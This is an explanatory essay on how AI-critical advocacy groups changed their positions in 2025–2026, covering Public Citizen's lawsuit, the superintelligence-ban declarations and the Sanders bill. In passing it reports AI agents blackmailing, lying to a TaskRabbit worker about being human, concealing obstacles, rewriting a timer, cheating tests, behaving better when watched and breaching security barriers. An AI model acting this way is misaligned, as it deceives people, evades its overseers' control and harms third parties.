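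Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle whether an AI can act autonomously.

Denying that models act in unintended ways could weaken the legal case against AI companies. Negligence claims usually depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. If OpenAI publishes tests in which its model conceals obstacles, it cannot easily argue in court that such behaviour was unforeseeable. A plaintiff who insists that models only follow instructions gives up that evidence, and may also draw attention to the customer who wrote the instructions.

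Gebru and Bender are probably right that better security would have stopped several of the incidents. But a breach needs both a weakness and something that exploits it, and companies will secure their systems differently if they expect their own agents to exploit the weaknesses. Futrelle, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), saw the summer's reports as a reason both to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The piece appeared in *The Nation*, a magazine about as critical of the technology industry as Gebru and Bender are.

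### Which demands of 2023 reach an agent

Labelling AI content would have helped least, because agents do harm by deleting files, sending messages or breaking into computers. Even the notice Public Citizen wanted on all AI content would only have marked the blackmail letter to Kyle as AI-generated.

Disclosure works better for the TaskRabbit lie. Public Citizen wanted to forbid AI tools from presenting themselves as human, which covers that case exactly. But because the model came up with the lie, a company can comply only by training and testing its models not to deceive people about being AI, which is harder than adding a line to a website. Disclosure to the public does not help when no member of the public is involved, as in the breach at OpenAI. A duty to report the incident to a regulator would be useful there. The EU's AI Act now requires such reporting for serious incidents with the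 most capable models, but the three long reports of 2023 did not recommend it in connection with autonomous behaviour.

Liability suits agents well because a victim need not show that anyone intended the harm. The Norwegian Consumer Council's demand for clarity about who in the supply chain pays for harm has become more useful than it was for chatbots, because one company may train an agent's model, another may build the software around it, and a customer may give the agent too many permissions. However, liability applies only after the damage is done, and it requires a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. It would be little help against a very large disaster, or against someone who modifies an open model and disappears.

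The council wanted audits to include access to training data, labelling, content moderation and algorithms, which would help to find bias or stolen personal data. But nobody could have predicted from o3's training data that it would rewrite a timer. To discover such behaviour, auditors have to give the finished model tools and watch it work on long tasks, as METR does, and allow for the possibility that it behaves better when it recognises a test. The audit power the groups asked for could have covered this work, but the items they listed did not include it.

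The council also proposed pre-approval for certain uses, such as those where a model could exploit children or discriminate. Those criteria would have missed a coding agent. A broader rule requiring a regulator to approve any agent before release might have caught the blackmail and the cheating, since researchers found both with tests that needed fairly few resources. It would not have covered agents that a developer uses only internally. This gap has become important because agents that work on AI development can cause damage inside a company before any customer sees them. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

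Public Citizen's proposal to require a licence before training would have closed that gap. The group never gave a justification for requiring the licence that early, but agents provide one. A regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, but it can make the licence depend on how the developer will contain the model, monitor it and report accidents, and it can revoke the licence if the developer fails. Under those conditions, a regulator would have had authority over the July breach at OpenAI from the first day. The licence Public Citizen described had no such conditions, so much would have depended on the agency's engineers.

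Of the early recommendations, a pause would have covered agents most completely while it lasted. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Every agent in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 came after that request, but a six-month pause would only have delayed them unless someone had used the time to make them safer. Public Citizen wanted a pause until strong safeguards were in place, but it mostly cited harms from chatbots and deepfakes. If Congress had responded with good laws on fraud, privacy and election advertising, that pause could have ended without any rule about agents.

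## How the groups revised or kept their positions, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Public Citizen asked for a pause mainly because of chatbots and deepfakes. In November 2026 it asked a court to stop five companies from building new models, partly because the companies might lose control of them. Other critics changed their positions less. Some still described models much as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had in 2021, while others concentrated on the power of the companies, an argument that depends less on what the models can do.

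### Keeping the old description

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. They called AI "a con: a bill of goods you are being sold", according to *The left is missing out on AI*, a Transformer essay by Dan Kagan-Kans that criticizes their view. They also predicted that AI would make people's jobs much worse rather than replace them.

Kagan-Kans found this prediction baffling because it means employers would fill jobs with software that cannot do them. But employers can misjudge what they are buying. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman mentions that the payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer-service workers with AI, then quietly rehired people because customers couldn't stand the bot. Bregman thinks Bender is badly wrong about AI, but his example fits the prediction quite well. The prediction does assume that the software stays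 bad at the work. A union that expects the software to fail will prepare to win the old jobs back, and that preparation will be little help if the software turns out to be good enough.

In May 2026 the BBC looked at why AI companies seem to want people to fear their products. Bender called the companies' warnings "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also repeated the argument that such warnings distract from present harms such as environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

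Bender had reason to be suspicious, because companies announce abilities that outsiders cannot test, but "unsubstantiated" was already too strong. Bregman notes that in April the UK government's AI Security Institute had published assessments of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute, which sells neither model, reported that both could find and exploit critical security flaws. Bender's point about the environment doesn't depend on the word, since a data centre uses the same electricity whether the model is powerful or oversold.

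Amnesty International also kept the old wording. Its undated briefing *Unlawful by Design* describes generative AI as creating "new" content (Amnesty's quotation marks) by "mimicking or approximating the data" that companies fed it. Amnesty argues that companies break human rights law when they scrape personal and creative material from the web without people's knowledge or consent. It says this scraping violates privacy, enables discrimination and threatens freedom of expression and thought.

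Amnesty's privacy argument, like EPIC's 2024 privacy chapter, concerns how companies get the data, regardless of what the model does with it afterwards. Amnesty could delete the word "mimicking" without weakening this argument, so the mathematics of 2026 gave it little reason to change its position.

### Power instead of progress

The AI Now Institute went further in its 2025 report and treated the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a mythology. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise that large can outweigh any present harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people were not going to coordinate to solve climate change anyway. By his reasoning, the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve the problem.

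The institute also argued that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It recalled the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent a billion dollars on a similar promise and failed even by its own standards.

AI Now's best evidence is an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, about three quarters of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a good reason to distrust a chief executive who says AGI is months away, but it is a poor guide to what models will be able to do short of AGI, when they could still break into a hospital's computers.

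AI Now also repeated the strong form of the no-novelty claim. Citing Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell, it wrote that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture a year later contradicted this, unless "create" is defined so that no result could count as evidence of it.

Very little in the institute's programme depends on the claim. The AI Now Institute wants campaigners to treat AI as "a fight about power, not progress" and to start with issues that people meet in daily life. It names three:

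- The use of AI by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to justify dismantling public services.
- Data centres, which raise energy bills, pollute the air and use scarce water. Local activists in the Netherlands and Chile had won pauses in construction, and a consumer group in Indiana had called for a moratorium on the largest centres.
- Software that sets a customer's price or a worker's wage from intimate personal data.

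All of these harms would be just as real if models could reason. A company can also gain power over workers with quite simple software, as long as the workers have to obey it. The programme therefore doesn't depend on how capable models are, and a local council can understand a water shortage without a theory of machine intelligence.

But AI Now gives up a strong argument about power when it calls advanced AI a myth. Bregman makes that argument using the "intelligence curse", an idea he takes from the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Rulers of oil states can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Similarly, if machines did most of the work, their owners would no longer need other people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and democracy might lose its main support. The argument gets stronger as the machines get better, so an organisation that fights corporate power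 would have more to fear from AI if it works.

AI Now objected to warnings about existential risk partly because, it wrote, they make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage people to adopt those systems, and feed the idea of an arms race with China. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that in October 2025 President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the risks. The administration wanted fast development, yet it attacked the same kind of warning that AI Now believed was speeding development up.

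### Useful agents and a "stochastic flock"

In February, Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities at Cambridge, tried to update the parrot metaphor in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio 2026). He accepted that agents were useful and improving. He warned other critics against basing their case on the failures of models, because "systems that don't work would pose no threat to labor". If AI were useless, its opponents could wait for the industry to collapse.

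Salvaggio still thought the 2021 description "holds". In his view, an agent is many parrots working together, a "stochastic flock", and is no more accountable for its code than a chatbot is for its sentences. He expected a flood of "slopware", software that people produce with AI faster than anyone can review it. In one of his examples, a household budget program works for the single man who made it, but a fixed value hidden in the code leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. In another, a small town generates a program to schedule its rubbish collection, which keeps sending requests to a file that it deletes every night.

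These accidents are plausible, and they show why criticism is more urgent when AI is useful, since a bad program does harm only if someone runs it. Salvaggio also wrote that it is mathematically impossible to stop language models from ever making things up, so people should not trust code the models write until someone has verified it. This is sensible, although software can now do some of the verifying, as the checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed nine months later.

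The parrot metaphor still works here because Salvaggio uses it to say that a model cannot be held responsible, which is the moral version of the no-agency claim, rather than to predict what a model will be unable to do. The metaphor fits the break-ins of the following summer less well. Slopware does damage because its makers were careless and the program fails, but an agent that gets round a security barrier has succeeded at something its makers did not want, so checking its code for mistakes would not be enough.

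### Public Citizen goes to court

On 12 November 2026 the non-profits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

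They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private parties to challenge business practices that break other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful:

- Building AI systems that improve themselves over and over.
- Developing AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
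- Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
- Deploying systems that hack into other people's computers.
- Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim looks the strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal. No American statute prohibits companies from building AGI, so the claim against building it needs a broader legal theory. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat, presumably because this law requires private plaintiffs to show that they suffered a loss themselves.

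The complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. These remarks are weak evidence of the actual risk, since Altman's sounds like a joke and Amodei's figure is a guess.

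The companies' warnings are more useful for showing what the companies knew. If they were sincere, the companies foresaw the danger and carried on. Bender believes the warnings are marketing, in which case the companies would have to admit that in court.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning that society had a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, J.B. Branch called the letter hypocritical because the same companies were paying lobbyists to weaken the rules. He argued that a threat serious enough for urgent government action was serious enough for binding rules on the companies. Branch shares Bender's distrust of the people giving such warnings, but he uses their claims to argue for regulation, while Bender dismisses the claims as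 empty.

### How much Public Citizen changed

Public Citizen had asked for a pause in April 2023, and its undated list of recommendations covered development as well as deployment, so the demand itself is not new. The reasons and the target have changed much more:

| | 2023 reports and recommendations | Lawsuit of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Developing and deploying generative AI in general | Developing and deploying new models at five companies |
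| Main reason | Harms such as fraud and disinformation, with catastrophe second | Catastrophe, hacking by AI agents and loss of control |
| Warnings by companies | Reported, but not the basis of the demand | Central evidence |
| Who would act | Congress, through a new agency | A state judge |

Public Citizen also changed how it describes AI. Claypool and Hunt had attributed everything an AI tool does to human agency, but in 2026 Branch said the companies' "systems breached security barriers and attacked other companies". Public Citizen still holds the companies responsible, so it has kept the moral version of the claim that AI has no agency. It has dropped the behavioural version, because a system that can escape its developers' control can act in ways they did not direct.

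The change came late and fairly quickly. In October and November 2025, a list of publications by Public Citizen shows, the group was asking OpenAI to withdraw its video generator Sora 2 and the government to stop using the chatbot Grok. On 10 December, Branch gave a congressional committee six concerns about AI, among them attacks on state laws, the treatment of workers and a possible investment bubble. Loss of control was not one of the six. The committee dealt with financial services, which may explain some of the selection, but it's still striking that within a year the group had gone from warning of a bubble to warning of superintelligence. (Both could be true, since investors can overpay for something dangerous.)

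In March 2026 Public Citizen signed a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The public did not learn of the summer's break-ins until months later, so those incidents cannot be the only reason for the change, and public opinion may be another. In April, Public Citizen told lawmakers in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) that voters in both parties supported "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Its president, Robert Weissman, had also refused to rule out loss of control as early as 2023, so the group had less to retract than Bender would have.

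No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November, but a related case had already had some effect. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards, a spokesperson told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. The site also mentions a suit that accuses several AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development. Companies may therefore face legal trouble if they arrange a pause among themselves, which a court order or a law from Congress would avoid.

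### Who signed for a ban on superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that a group of scientists and public figures wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported developing it.

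*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, President Obama's security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry. None of the people it names led a consumer or privacy organisation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal only required adequate safety measures first and was not really a ban. The drug-approval rules on which Public Citizen modelled its demands in 2023 follow much the same principle.

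Five months later, consumer groups and unions signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in larger numbers. The declaration came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in New Orleans. Its signatories include Public Citizen, Common Cause, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The activist groups PauseAI and ControlAI also signed it.

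The declaration combines demands that were common in 2023 with new ones about control. The signatories want clear labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, rights to delete personal data from training sets, and tests of chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts. They also want an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction or resist shutdown. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, they want an independent review before anyone develops it. This review is similar to the licence before training that Public Citizen proposed.

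An organisation can take on superintelligence without leaving its mandate, as SAG-AFTRA did when it signed the declaration. The declaration warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs, so a union can see a ban on superintelligence as a way to protect jobs.

The declaration's list of organisations does not include EPIC, the AI Now Institute, Amnesty International, the Norwegian Consumer Council or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a leading digital-rights group. They may have disagreed with the text, not wanted to sign alongside Bannon or never considered signing. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, and Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC for many years, signed as individuals.

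The length of the list proves little, because it also includes a travel website and a Christian school. The overlaps between lists are more informative. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, support a joint statement on the AI Now Institute's website. Demand Progress Education Fund, the Economic Security Project and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy signed both that statement and the New Orleans declaration. An undated appeal to Congress on behalf of workers, on the Economic Policy Institute's website, lists the Consumer Federation of America, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology alongside the Future of Life Institute.

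The two camps of 2023 therefore cooperate more than their arguments suggest, at least in the United States. Bender and Hanna seem unusual in treating the danger as imaginary, and Public Citizen seems equally unusual in suing to stop development. Many groups appear to hold positions between these and sign whatever suits their current campaign. Their signatures show that they could accept a text, but not what their staff believe about language models.

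### Whether dismissing AI cost the left influence

The old description also became the subject of a political quarrel. In his Transformer essay, Kagan-Kans accused the American left of refusing to take AI seriously and leaving the subject to the right. He quoted four left-leaning magazines that described chatbots in nearly the same terms. The *New York Review of Books*, for example, wrote that they "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier text. He also cited the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "word guessing program".

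Kagan-Kans traced the consensus to Bender. He argued that her claim about form and meaning is philosophical, so better models cannot affect it. Readers who encountered the claim third-hand mistook it for a measurement of what models could do. He thought universities had made the problem worse. Optimistic researchers had left for companies with more computing power, and by the time an academic study passed peer review, the models it tested were out of date.

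Kagan-Kans thinks the practical danger of dismissing AI as fake is that people won't prepare for it. In autumn 2025 the magazine *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, and weeks later companies released three much stronger models. He also reported that 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

He is right that the description misled people who treated it as a forecast. His evidence about influence is weaker, since it comes mostly from magazines, podcasts and social media, and he admits that left-of-centre politicians did better than the intellectuals. The figures on consultants cover who uses the tools, which is little evidence of who writes the laws. The description also did not make the consumer groups passive, since the Norwegian Consumer Council produced about forty principles and demands while calling models a "mash-up".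 Transformer disclosed in another article that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who had written a history of the AGI idea for the AI Now Institute, replied that the left was in fact leading on the issue. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy found his rebuttal persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil-rights and consumer groups in California. She wrote that the coalition had made real progress there and had always assumed AI would have profound effects.

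Bracy thinks it hardly matters politically whether AGI is near, because the technology is already changing society. She complains that progressive groups talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while people worry about their children, their relationships and what it means to be human. She thinks conservatives speak to those worries better. At the New Orleans meeting, a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot moved Bracy to tears. Bracy also realised there that she had never met 97% of the people in the room.

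Bracy's account is more convincing than the simple charge that the left dismissed AI, because it also explains why groups that took AI seriously had trouble reaching the public. She adds that these campaigns are expensive and that her side has less money than the right or the AI safety groups. But her account is one campaigner's view of her own field, and a group that wants a bigger audience will naturally blame messaging and funding.

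Bregman attacked the sceptics harder, comparing them to people who deny climate change and saying they kept changing their objections: first AI could not reason, then no serious business used it, then the whole industry was a bubble. Some critics did argue like this. But Bregman also wrote that Bender, Gebru and Chomsky all expected AI to hit a wall "any minute now", which is unfair to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", much of which was about harms that grow as models become more fluent. The climate comparison also oversimplifies, because climate scientists agree about the cause of warming, while AI researchers still disagree about where their methods will lead.

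Public Citizen would disagree with Bregman's conclusions too. He opposes a moratorium because he expects companies would move their data centres from California to Texas, or from Texas to Abu Dhabi. He would prefer governments to hire experts, negotiate treaties and build more computing power in democracies. His objection is strong against a ban in one state but weaker against an order that binds the leading companies themselves. Such an order would still not bind their Chinese competitors.

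The evidence of the groups' influence is mixed. Branch told the House committee that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Public Citizen had opposed the proposal, but so had many conservatives. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep it under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports that few people believed either party had an advantage on the issue.

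By then a left-wing politician had made the most sweeping proposal. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, which partly answers Bregman's worry about companies moving abroad.

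Apart from the permanent ban, the bill is close to Public Citizen's undated list, but Sanders and Casar justify it mainly by the danger that people will lose control of AI. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and could veto the bill.
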